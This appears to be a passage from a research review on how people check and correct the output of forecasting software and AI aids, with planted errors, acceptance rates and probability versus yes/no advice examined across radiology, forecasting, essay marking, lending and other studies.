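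Letting people revise a model's forecasts also made them more willing to use the model unchanged later. In the fourth experiment, 30% of the people who could change the forecasts in the first round chose to use the model without any changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who could not. People who had been able to revise were also less put off when they learned how large their errors had been. This tolerance is useful when the model is good, but when the model is poor it could stop people from noticing that they should look for something better.

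The experiments give some support to letting people change a decision aid's output, because the chance to make a small change persuaded participants to accept most of it. This effect had little to do with checking. Dietvorst and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked for evidence that a particular forecast was wrong, and the participants had no new evidence to find.

### Sales forecasts in companies

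Users outside the laboratory may have information that the aid lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a model that predicts who will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should overrule the model's prediction for that person, however accurate the model usually is. A sales planner may know about a promotion next month or a supplier that has run out of stock.

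In many companies, software produces a first forecast of demand and planners then adjust it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 such forecasts to see whether the adjustments improved accuracy. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than planners who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues take this as a sign of a general bias towards optimism. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin had already concluded from the forecasts of four large companies that planners made too many adjustments.

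According to Dietvorst and colleagues' summary of the 2009 research, large adjustments tended to reduce the error, but planners also made many small, unnecessary ones that brought no benefit. A change in the right direction improves a forecast whenever it is less than twice the forecast's error. For example, if the software predicts 100 sales and the true figure is 110, any increase of less than 20 helps. A small change in the right direction is therefore almost certain to help a little. If small changes bring no benefit on average, planners must be making many of them in the wrong direction.

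A plausible explanation is that planners make large changes when they have a specific reason, such as a cancelled order, and small changes when the forecast merely looks a bit off. Feddersen's review describes several field studies that fit this account:

- In a British healthcare company, managers were good at picking out the inaccurate forecasts, and their large adjustments improved accuracy more often than their small ones. They were also too optimistic.
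- In a later case study of a British pharmaceutical company, published by Fildes and Goodwin in 2021, large downward adjustments helped, while upward ones, especially small ones, reduced accuracy on average.
- In another company, people who knew the particular products made significantly better forecasts, but people who knew only the industry did not.

People in companies sometimes adjust forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. A planner may change a number to show that they have reviewed it, or to give colleagues the smooth-looking forecast they prefer. Feddersen's examples also include managers who push forecasts up or down to suit their own department. All of these changes would appear in a log of revisions as signs of an active user, although none involves looking for evidence against the forecast.

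One simple way to reduce unnecessary changes is to make them slightly harder. Feddersen describes an experiment by Paul Goodwin in which people had to explicitly request a change or give a reason for it. They made fewer harmful adjustments but kept making beneficial ones. In Beck and colleagues' study, by contrast, when rejecting a figure took more work, participants rejected fewer correct figures but also let more errors through. The results may differ because people who know why they are changing a forecast can easily state the reason, whereas finding the right value in a table is work even for someone who has spotted a real error.

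### Showing how a forecast was made

A planner who can see how the software arrived at its number might find it easier to tell when it has missed something. Feddersen tested this with 230 online participants who reviewed two-week sales forecasts for food products, based on real data from the retailer Walmart. They used one of three displays:

- **Opaque:** participants saw past sales and the forecast, and could drag any day's forecast up or down.
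- **Transparent:** they also saw the parts that the software had added together to make each forecast.
- **Adjustable:** they could also change those parts directly.

For one Monday in late May, for example, the software started from a general level of 72 sales. It subtracted 28 for the time of year and 17 because Mondays are slow, then added 43 for the Memorial Day holiday, which gave a forecast of about 70. A planner who knew the shop would be closed for the holiday could see that the error was in the holiday adjustment.

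| Display | Forecasts changed | Size of changes | Final error compared with the software's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 86% | 0.38 | 7% larger |
| Transparent | 78% | 0.25 | 5% larger |
| Adjustable | 62% | 0.32 | 8% larger |

(The size of changes is relative to the total change that would have made the forecasts perfect.)

Participants made fewer and smaller changes with the transparent display than with the opaque one, but the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. With the adjustable display, many people did not change the forecasts, while some redrew a whole component and made very large errors. Participants with the opaque display were the most satisfied. They also felt they understood the software better than those with the adjustable display did, although they had seen nothing of how it worked.

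The study's conditions made it hard for revisions to improve the forecasts. Participants had no information beyond the sales history, and they could change a forecast without financial risk because they earned a bonus for each improvement and lost nothing for making one worse. They also chose which version of the study to join, and Feddersen suspects that more experienced workers chose the opaque version because it paid better for the time.

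One forecast was visibly too low compared with past sales, and participants with all three displays made it more accurate by raising it. They could use evidence against the aid when the chart made that evidence obvious. For most of the other products, the software's forecasts were already good, and participants' changes tended to make them less accurate.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

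People who have useful information of their own can also gain nothing from an aid if they combine the two badly. The working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. (Two of the researchers also ran the fact-checking experiment described earlier.) The radiologists examined chest X-rays and estimated the probability that each patient had certain conditions. In some cases they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. Because many of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the combined opinion of five specialists.

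The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal user who combined its probabilities with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probability, the average distance between their answer and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%.

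The average combined gains and losses in accuracy. The AI made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. An ideal user would never lose accuracy on average from seeing more information, because they could always ignore it.

To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared what the same radiologist said about the same patient with and without the AI. They described the final answer with this formula:

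log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

*L* is the strength of the AI's evidence, measured as how many times more likely the AI's output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. A perfect user would have *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and would include in *L* only evidence they didn't already have.

The radiologists departed from this in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight, with *b* estimated at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87. They also treated the AI's probability as independent of their own information, although both came partly from the same X-ray. A model that included the second mistake fitted the data much better than models without it.

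Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that is six times as likely in patients with the condition as in those without it, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or 40%. The AI detects the same shadow and a faint texture that the radiologist missed. The texture is half as likely in patients with the condition as in other patients, so the AI's odds are 3 to 9, or 25%.

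The only new evidence is the texture, so the radiologist should halve the odds, which lowers the estimate to 25%. But a radiologist who forgets that the AI has also seen the shadow will see the AI's 25% as a second piece of evidence that the condition is present, because it is higher than the usual 10%.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's 25% | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 40% |
| Counts only the new evidence, at full weight | 25% |
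| Counts only the new evidence, with *b* = 0.26 | 36% |
| Treats it all as new evidence, at full weight | 67% |
| Treats it all as new evidence, with *b* = 0.26 | 47% |

(For simplicity, the table keeps *d* at 1.)

Giving the AI too little weight is a milder mistake than counting shared evidence twice. A radiologist who only underweights the AI moves from 40% to 36%, which is in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues proved that such a person, as long as they give their own information its full weight, can never make worse decisions on average with the AI than without it. Counting shared evidence twice can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. In this example, advice to trust the AI more would do further harm by pushing the answer from 47% towards 67%.

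The researchers then sorted the radiologists' actual cases by how double-counting should affect them, and measured how much the AI had changed the error in each group. The error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1). It averaged 0.22 overall.

| Expected effect of double-counting | Share of cases | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A move in the right direction, and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
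| A move in the right direction, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| A move in the wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The AI appeared to make no difference on average because smaller losses in most cases offset the large gains in the other quarter. Multiplying each change by its share of cases and adding the results gives almost exactly zero.

The researchers did not register their comparison of the models in advance. The formula describes only the radiologists' answers, not their thinking, and the radiologists may never have considered whether the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. But the explanation accounts for why the AI's uncertain probabilities made people less accurate, which simple distrust of the AI can't explain.

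A user can give an aid too little weight overall and still end up too close to it in particular cases, because the right weight depends on how much of the aid's evidence is new to the user. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modeled users who always count shared evidence twice. If little of the evidence overlaps, even a weak AI helps these users. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one makes up for the double-counting. If most of the evidence overlaps, they are always better off working alone or leaving the decision to the AI than combining the two.

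Users would find an aid's estimate easier to correct if they knew what it was based on, but a general description may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 example cases and made them pass a test on the instructions. The radiologists still could not tell from a single probability whether the AI had noticed the same shadow they had.

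## How users correct drafts and answers with several parts

A user who distrusts an aid's number can only move it up or down, but one who distrusts a draft has to find the part that is wrong. Correcting a draft takes four steps:

1. Divide the output into parts that can be right or wrong separately.
2. Notice a part that may be wrong.
3. Check that part against some evidence.
4. Keep the part, repair it by hand, ask the aid to regenerate it, or discard it.

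Finding the errors in an answer with several parts can be difficult. Suppose an aid summarises a lease and writes that the rent is £900 a month, falls due on the 1st and includes water. A tenant who looks up only the amount of the rent has checked one of three claims. Even a tenant who checks each claim separately can miss an inconsistency between them. For example, a summary might say that a lease starts on 1 March, runs for a year and ends on 31 August. These details cannot all be correct, although each looks normal alone.

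An aid can help with the second step by highlighting the parts most likely to be wrong. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 professional editors of machine translations. The highlights' usefulness depended on the type of text, the language and the editor's speed. Highlights made by people and by software had only modestly different effects, so more accurate highlighting may not help much by itself.

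### Why "accepted" and "rejected" are not enough

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, of which eight are right and two are wrong. Five users handle it differently:

| What the user does | Original errors left in | Correct claims lost or spoiled | Correct claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the whole answer | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Discards the whole answer | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Fixes one error | 1 | 0 | 9 |
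| Fixes one error and "corrects" a true claim | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Fixes both errors | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If "accepted" means that the user changed nothing, the last three users are grouped with the one who threw everything away. If it means that the user kept some of the answer, they are grouped with the one who changed nothing. Counting the correct claims at the end also misses differences between users. The first and fourth users both finish with eight, although the fourth found a real error and then made a new one.

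Three measures describe the result better:

- Errors caught: the share of the aid's errors that the user identifies.
- Errors left in: the share of the aid's errors that remain in the final version.
- Correct parts wrongly changed: the share of the aid's correct parts that the user removes or makes wrong.

The first two percentages need not add up to 100%. A user may spot a false date but replace it with another false one, or delete a paragraph because it is dull and thereby remove an error they never noticed. Omissions need a separate count, because counting them requires first deciding what the answer should contain.

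The third measure shows whether the user can tell right parts from wrong ones. Someone who changes three of the ten claims at random will, on average, change 30% of the errors and 30% of the correct claims. Catching 30% of the errors is therefore evidence of skill only if the user changes much less than 30% of the correct ones.

Users who catch most errors can still leave at least one in many drafts. If a user has a 70% chance of catching each error, independently of the others, they will catch both errors in a two-error answer 49% of the time. With five errors, the chance of catching them all falls to 17%.

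To measure how well users correct a draft or answer, researchers have to know which parts were wrong. They can plant the errors or ask experts to mark them. Many studies of people working with drafts do neither and record only what the users changed.

### Animators who weighed the cost of a fix

*OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) describes software that plans how to animate a sketch. The software first proposes which pen strokes belong to which object, such as a bird or a branch, and then proposes a path for each object to follow. After each stage, users can accept the proposal, edit it by hand or ask for another. Eight people aged 20 to 25 each animated two sketches this way and two entirely by hand.

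The eight people immediately accepted 27 of the 32 proposals. Five of them intervened on one proposal each. Two repaired the proposal by hand, one asked for a new version twice, and two asked for a new version and then repaired it.

In interviews, participants said they repaired small faults by hand, such as a stroke assigned to the wrong object, partly because a new version might spoil the parts that were already right. They asked for a new version when the fault was easy to describe but tedious to fix, such as an object moving in the wrong direction. When a correction didn't seem worth the trouble, they accepted proposals that differed slightly from what they had imagined. Some accepted an unexpected movement because they liked it.

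Correcting proposed paths took longer than accepting them, but was probably still quicker than specifying the paths by hand. Participants spent a median of 37 seconds on paths they accepted at once and 93 seconds on those they repaired or regenerated. Specifying the paths by hand took 158 seconds. Only four of the corrections involved paths, so these figures are rough.

The 84% acceptance rate does not show how carefully people checked the proposals, because nobody scored them. The 27 accepted proposals may include good ones, ones with faults that people missed, and ones with faults that people saw and tolerated. With eight participants and five interventions, the study is useful mainly for the reasons people gave.

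### Teaching assistants and AI comments on essays

Professionals made similar choices in a much larger study. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in an economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. An AI checked each essay against about 35 criteria. For each one, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. The teaching assistant could reverse the judgement and insert, edit or ignore the comment. The comment boxes started empty, so students saw an AI comment only if a teaching assistant inserted it.

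Across 703 essays, the assistants reversed 11.3% of the AI's judgements. They inserted 3,141 AI comments and 1,348 standard comments from earlier years, then edited 806 of these comments (about 18%). They asked for a new AI comment only 230 times. One assistant explained that when they knew what the student needed to say, "it's just easier for me to type it in".

Some of the edits show why a comment can be worth keeping even when it isn't good enough to send. One student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes", but the criterion required "substitutes in consumption". An assistant used the AI's comment on this point but added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Without that question, the student might have thought the essay already met the criterion.

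The trial also gives a rough idea of how many wrong judgements the assistants left in. An expert assessed 60 of the essays on every criterion and agreed with the AI's method of judging 84.6% of the time. If the expert was right, about 15% of the AI's judgements were wrong, but the assistants reversed only 11%. Even if every reversal was correct, they left in about a quarter of the errors. The comparison is loose because the expert's sample did not match the essays the assistants marked with the AI, and many of the disagreements probably concerned borderline answers.

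The 88.7% may also include judgements that the assistants never looked at, because the AI's judgement was already in place and leaving it there required no action. In interviews, the assistants said that they made up their own minds before looking at the AI's judgement. They spent about as long on each essay as they did without the AI, which fits with careful checking but could also reflect the extra text they had to read.

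Students who received feedback prepared with the AI scored about five percentage points higher on their revised essays but did no better on a later test. Lu and colleagues scored the essays with the same AI method that had produced the judgements. Some of the gain may therefore come from students learning what the AI counted as a good answer, including any mistakes in its judgements that the assistants had not corrected.

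### Professionals who changed almost nothing

The assistants' corrections look extensive compared with those in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The study's 61 participants worked in management, sales, marketing or human resources. Each dealt with a simulated work problem, such as a customer demanding a large discount, and explained their reasoning. An AI then extracted about 15 points of professional knowledge from what they had written, and participants could edit or remove any of them.

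On average, the 61 people removed fewer than one point each and edited even fewer. Based on these averages, the group changed about 38 of roughly 900 points, or 4%. At least 42 people changed nothing.

This could be passive acceptance, or the points may have been accurate. They came from the participants' own words, which makes mistakes easier to recognise, and the researchers planted no errors because they were studying whether people would share their expertise with AI systems. On average, participants rated the effort of reviewing the points at between 4.5 and 4.9 on a seven-point scale, which isn't what one would expect if they had clicked straight through, although they may have overstated their effort.

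The teaching assistants also had more reason to make corrections, because they used the AI's judgements to score their students' essays. The professionals' points were part of an exercise, so a slightly wrong one would have done them little harm. Lu and colleagues' logs offer some support for this explanation. The assistants reversed more than 2,700 judgements but moved the AI's highlights only 11 times. They told the researchers that they used the highlights only to find the evidence, so there was little point in correcting them once they had found it.

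### Radiology reports and medical notes

Researchers can plant errors in drafts to test whether people who change little are missing mistakes. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked one radiologist and two residents to report on 20 chest scans. For each scan, the reader edited either an AI draft or a standard template describing a normal chest. Half of the AI drafts contained one to three planted errors, including false findings and missed ones.

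In the study by Acosta and colleagues, final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors when readers started from an AI draft and 0.38 when they started from the template, a difference that could be due to chance. The median time was 435 seconds with the AI draft and 573 with the template. The study does not report how many of the planted errors remained. However, the 30 reports based on AI drafts contained about eight significant errors, and roughly half of those reports had started with at least one planted error. Readers must therefore have removed many of the planted errors, unless many were too minor to count as clinically significant.

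The template is also a partly accurate draft, because it is right about every healthy organ and wrong about every abnormality. The experiment suggests that readers correct an AI draft about as well as they correct the template, but it can't show whether they would do better starting from a blank page.

*RadMatch* (2026) better shows how many errors people find when finding them is their only task. Four radiologists marked the mistakes in reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted, and two of them read each report.

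| Errors planted in the report | Errors marked per reading | Added findings that radiologists graded as insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – |
| 1–2 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 3–4 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 5–7 | 4.2 | 65% |

If every mark corresponded to a planted error, the radiologists missed between 16% and 40% of the errors in the worst reports. They marked only three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors. Radiologists trying to finish a report would probably catch fewer errors than those asked to look for them.

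People can remove most of the errors from a draft when review is a normal part of the work. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites evidence that human checking of notes produced by speech recognition reduced the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

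Some designs make omissions even harder to notice. Acosta and colleagues' software highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI draft, whether or not it was accurate, so false findings stood out on the screen but missed ones did not. Similarly, the teaching assistants preferred an AI that was too strict, because they could easily dismiss a false complaint about an essay but might overlook a fault the AI had missed.

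### Doctors' replies to patients

For several years, hospitals have used AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and the drafts often need more than a light edit. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live trials seldom used the drafts, and that nearly all the drafts they did use needed changes. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts they received.

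When physicians use a draft, they often keep some parts and change others. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the physician kept the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of more than 10,000 replies that included examples of physicians keeping the pleasantries and rewriting the substance. Having drafts available made physicians spend longer reading and didn't reduce the time they spent replying.

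This pattern makes sense if the drafts are consistently polite but less often right about the patient. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context.

Doctors use few of the drafts, which is evidence that busy doctors don't send whatever the software writes. But the rate of use doesn't measure how safe the replies are. A doctor who discards four drafts out of five may still overlook a wrong dose in the fifth, and researchers can't detect that from a record of edits unless someone has also marked the errors in the drafts.

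### A data analysis that looked finished

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of missed errors. In the study, 20 professionals at a technology company had 30 minutes to build, with an AI agent's help, a model that predicted which employees would leave. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute.

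Ma and colleagues knew from their own trials that the AI tended to do badly at predicting which employees would leave. It would use some of the data to invent a measure of who was likely to leave, then "predict" that measure from the same data. This is as if someone defined likely leavers as people who work late, then claimed that working late predicts leaving with over 90% accuracy. The code runs and the accuracy looks high, but the result provides no information about who will leave.

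Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of the models had this flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, though four of them had relatively high expertise in data science. One participant without much expertise asked the AI whether its work included everything the instructions required. This question checked only for missing parts, so it could not reveal that the existing parts were worthless in combination.

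Participants then reviewed a different analysis without AI help, which contained errors that the researchers knew about:

| Error | Participants who missed it |
|---|---|
| The analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the software | 30% |
| The correlations were almost zero, but the text explained what a negative correlation would mean | 100% |

Readers could see the first error in the text itself, but to find the second they had to compare the text with the numbers. The other errors followed the same pattern: more than half of the participants caught most of those visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required checking a claim against its evidence.

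Lack of time was part of the problem. In the main task, the people who best understood what they had built completed an average of 30% of the required work, compared with 76% for the others. The sample was small and came from one company, but the result fits with the effort of checking described earlier. Half an hour may not be enough time to both finish the analysis and understand it.

Dividing an AI's reasoning into sections may make it easier to follow without making errors easier to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people AI solutions to problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and logic. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding the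 error in plain step-by-step text. They were also more likely to report errors in correct solutions when these used the formats they preferred.

### Do correct parts hide the wrong ones?

Partly accurate output is arguably more dangerous than plainly wrong output. A reader who finds several correct claims may stop checking before reaching the false one, and a small error may be harder to notice than a large one. If so, people would be least likely to catch the errors in the best drafts.

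Becoming less suspicious after finding correct claims is often reasonable. Suppose half of an aid's drafts are careful, with 2% of their claims wrong, and half are sloppy, with 30% wrong. Before reading a draft, the user should give any claim a 16% chance of being wrong. By Bayes' rule:

- If the user checks five claims and all are right, the chance that the next one is wrong falls to about 6%.
- If the user checks one claim and it is wrong, the chance for the next one rises to about 28%.

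Judging one claim in an answer by the accuracy of another fails when the claims differ in difficulty. In Recchia and colleagues' Lojban question, for example, the AI's correct translation of the opening phrase was little reason to trust its choice between the two disputed words.

To test whether correct parts hide wrong ones, an experimenter could place the same false claim in a mostly correct draft and in a poor one. *RadMatch* comes close to this test, since its reports contained different numbers of errors. The radiologists marked 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. The share they marked was therefore about the same or smaller in the reports with more errors, whereas it should have been larger if correct text concealed errors.

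The radiologists' grades are more consistent with the hypothesis. The researchers had designed every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded most of the added findings as insignificant, 83% in the reports with fewer errors and 65% in the worst ones. Perhaps a false finding looks more harmless in an otherwise accurate report. The false findings in the worst reports may also have been more serious, since the researchers did not plant the same errors in each report.

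The evidence on the size of errors is just as indirect, partly because "small" can mean several things. An error can be close to the truth, have minor consequences or leave few visible signs, but one of these doesn't always imply the others. The flaw in the employee models made them useless, yet nobody given a flawed model noticed the problem. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught most simple slips, such as swapped digits, but missed most of the errors that they could only spot by understanding the reporting rules. In both studies, the kind of check needed to find the error seems to have mattered most. But the errors also differed in other ways, so neither study isolates the effect of size or plausibility.

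A stronger test would vary how obvious an error is while keeping its type and the surrounding text the same. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers inserted subtle, clear and blatant versions of four types of error into scientific papers. However, the reviewers were AI models, and the researchers warn that a "subtle" error in a citation may not be as hard to find as a "subtle" error in the mathematics. Researchers testing human readers would also need to ask them which errors they had noticed and decided to leave. Some of the animators noticed small faults and accepted them, and a count of the remaining errors would wrongly treat those faults as missed.

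## Whether partial accuracy reduces passive acceptance

People changed many of the estimates and drafts described so far, but that does not show that they checked them more carefully than they would have checked a yes/no answer. The hypothesis is about similar people doing the same task with equally reliable aids. If it is true, people whose aid gives partly accurate output will look for more disconfirming evidence, and passively accept the output less often, than people whose aid gives right-or-wrong answers.

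It is hard to make the two aids equally reliable, because an estimate is almost never exactly right. One solution is to give both groups advice from the same model, so that some people see a house valuation of £310,000 and others see only that the house is worth more than £300,000. Another is to make accepting advice unchecked cost the same with both aids. A right-or-wrong aid might be wrong in 10% of cases, at a cost of £100 each time, while a partly accurate aid is slightly off in every case, at a cost of £10 each time. Accepting everything then costs an average of £10 per case with either aid.

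If people only weigh the effort of a check against the loss it prevents, and cannot tell which cases are wrong, they should treat these two aids alike. For partial accuracy to reduce passive acceptance, something else has to prompt people to check, such as having to decide how much of the output to keep.

An experimenter would also need to separate what the aid shows from what the user can do about it. For each version of the house valuation, some people could be allowed only to accept or reject it, and others to give their own figure. The experimenter would then have to record what evidence people look at, for instance by hiding it until they click on it, as Manzey and colleagues did. Counting changes is not enough, because someone who can take £1,000 off a valuation will probably leave fewer valuations untouched than someone who can only reject them, even if neither has checked anything.

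No published experiment appears to meet all these conditions. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed user studies of AI systems that explain their advice and knew of none that compared choices between categories with judgements on an ordered scale, such as price estimates. Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people could change a model's forecasts, but did not record whether anyone looked for evidence against the forecasts.

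### Loan specialists who saw a probability or a yes/no signal

The closest experiment varied what the aid showed. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided whether to approve or deny 50 real loan applications, seeing details such as the applicant's income, time in their current job and credit scores. Specialists earned $0.10 each time they approved an applicant who had repaid on time or denied one who had not.

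The AI was trained on data from 300,000 applicants and used all the information the specialists could see. Each specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay. In the other three they saw only whether this estimate was above or below a cut-off.

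| What the specialists saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI 82%. People did clearly better with the 50% signal than with any other format, including the full probability, which contains more information. The two-point gain from seeing the probability instead of no AI could be due to chance.

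Less information can help people who give an aid too little weight, as these specialists did. Suppose a specialist gives an applicant a 30% chance of repaying and the AI gives 60%. A specialist who averages the two gets 45% and denies the loan. If the specialist instead learns only that the AI's figure is above 50%, and knows that 80% of such applicants repay, the average is 55% and the specialist approves the loan. Approval is the better decision because the specialists' own views added no information about repayment to the AI's probability.

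This works only with a suitable cut-off. With a cut-off of 70%, the same applicant would get a "no" even though the AI predicts they will probably repay.

The result fits part of the hypothesis, since specialists followed the AI less closely when they saw the probability than when they saw the 50% signal. If their disagreements with the AI were unrelated to whether it was right, the paper's figures imply that they agreed with it on roughly 81% of applications when they saw the probability and 87% when they saw the 50% signal. But following the AI less closely made their decisions less accurate in this case.

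Dreyfuss and Hoong did not measure whether the specialists in the trial searched for evidence, and there was little to search for because the application was already on the screen. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% signal and about three seconds longer with the probability. They may have spent the extra time rereading the application, but Dreyfuss and Hoong think it more likely that a probability takes more effort to interpret.

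In every condition, the specialists' main task was to approve or deny the loan, so the trial cannot show what happens when people can keep part of an aid's output and change the rest. It offers some evidence on anchoring, because specialists saw the AI's signal before the application in a random 10% of cases. The order had no systematic effect on their decisions or on their own final estimates of the chance of repayment.

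### Alarms with several levels

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk made a similar comparison with alarms in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. They had 44 students check containers in a simulated chemical plant while also working on orders. The alarm system raised alerts for 68 of 100 containers, but only 43% of the alerts were right. One group saw identical alerts, while the other groups saw alerts graded by how likely they were to be right. All the students knew how likely each kind of alert they saw was to be right.

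| Alerts | Chance that an alert was right | Containers repaired after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | 18% | 1 of 34 |
| | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | 88% | 16 of 16 |

Students with graded alerts repaired 28 or 29 containers in total, compared with 38 for those with one-level alerts, but this difference could be due to chance. The students with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions, mainly because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They were no better at avoiding the more dangerous error of leaving a faulty container unrepaired.

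Grading therefore helped students choose which alerts to act on. It could not lead them to look for more evidence, because they had no way to check a container and only five seconds to decide.

Students whose alarm had three levels ignored nearly all the weakest alerts, so they may have treated it as a yes/no alarm with a stricter cut-off. A later comparison, *Do we really need more stages?*, supports this explanation. Both a yes/no alarm with a stricter cut-off and an alarm with more levels helped people tell real problems from false ones. People with the stricter yes/no alarm also missed the fewest real problems.

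In the loan trial, too, the choice of cut-off mattered at least as much as the choice between a probability and a yes/no signal. The signal with a 50% cut-off beat the probability by 4 points, and the signal with a 70% cut-off beat it by about 7. An experiment that compared a probability with only one yes/no signal, set at a poor cut-off, would make the probability look better than it should.

Changing only how the advice looks may do less. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how an aid displayed its judgements in a detection task and found that the format did not affect how much people depended on the aid.

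### People who reject good advice

People sometimes reject advice even from aids whose answers are either entirely right or entirely wrong. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, for example, rejected about a quarter of the recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. If people already reject an aid's advice often, there is less passive acceptance for a different form of output to reduce.

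*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly decided whether the advice was right.

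On the easier trials with AI advice, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and rejected right advice in 45.1%. The figures for cadets were 3.9% and 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice.

The 45% figure probably overstates how often people rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are about what we would expect if they had counted every easier trial with AI advice. If they did, the trials counted as rejections include many in which the participant was right at first and kept that answer when the AI agreed.

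We can make a rough correction by assuming that the AI was right in half of the trials and that participants' first answers were right as often as in the practice round (52% of the time for the public and 77% for the cadets).

| | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Kept a wrong answer after right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 35% | 80% |
| Cadets | 10% | 51% |

The conclusion still holds after the correction. It would also hold if the public's first answers had been right 80% of the time, which would make the two figures for the public about 22% and 51%. But rejecting this advice may have been reasonable, because the AI was right only half the time and, on the easier trials, participants could see all the features they needed.

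The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the source of the advice had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%), so they were not simply more stubborn. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often. But the cadets also scored higher in practice, and they took part three years later than the public, when they had probably had more experience with AI. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and familiarity with AI, though such adjustments can't rule out every other explanation.

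### Telling good advice from bad

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance to accept advice in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong.

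People could therefore tell right advice from wrong, but only slightly. Out of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed and was right in about 21, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13. Applying the rates above to these 34 disagreements gives the following results:

- People ended up with the right answer in about 17.5 of them.
- Tossing a coin would have given 17 right answers.
- Always siding with the AI would have given 21.

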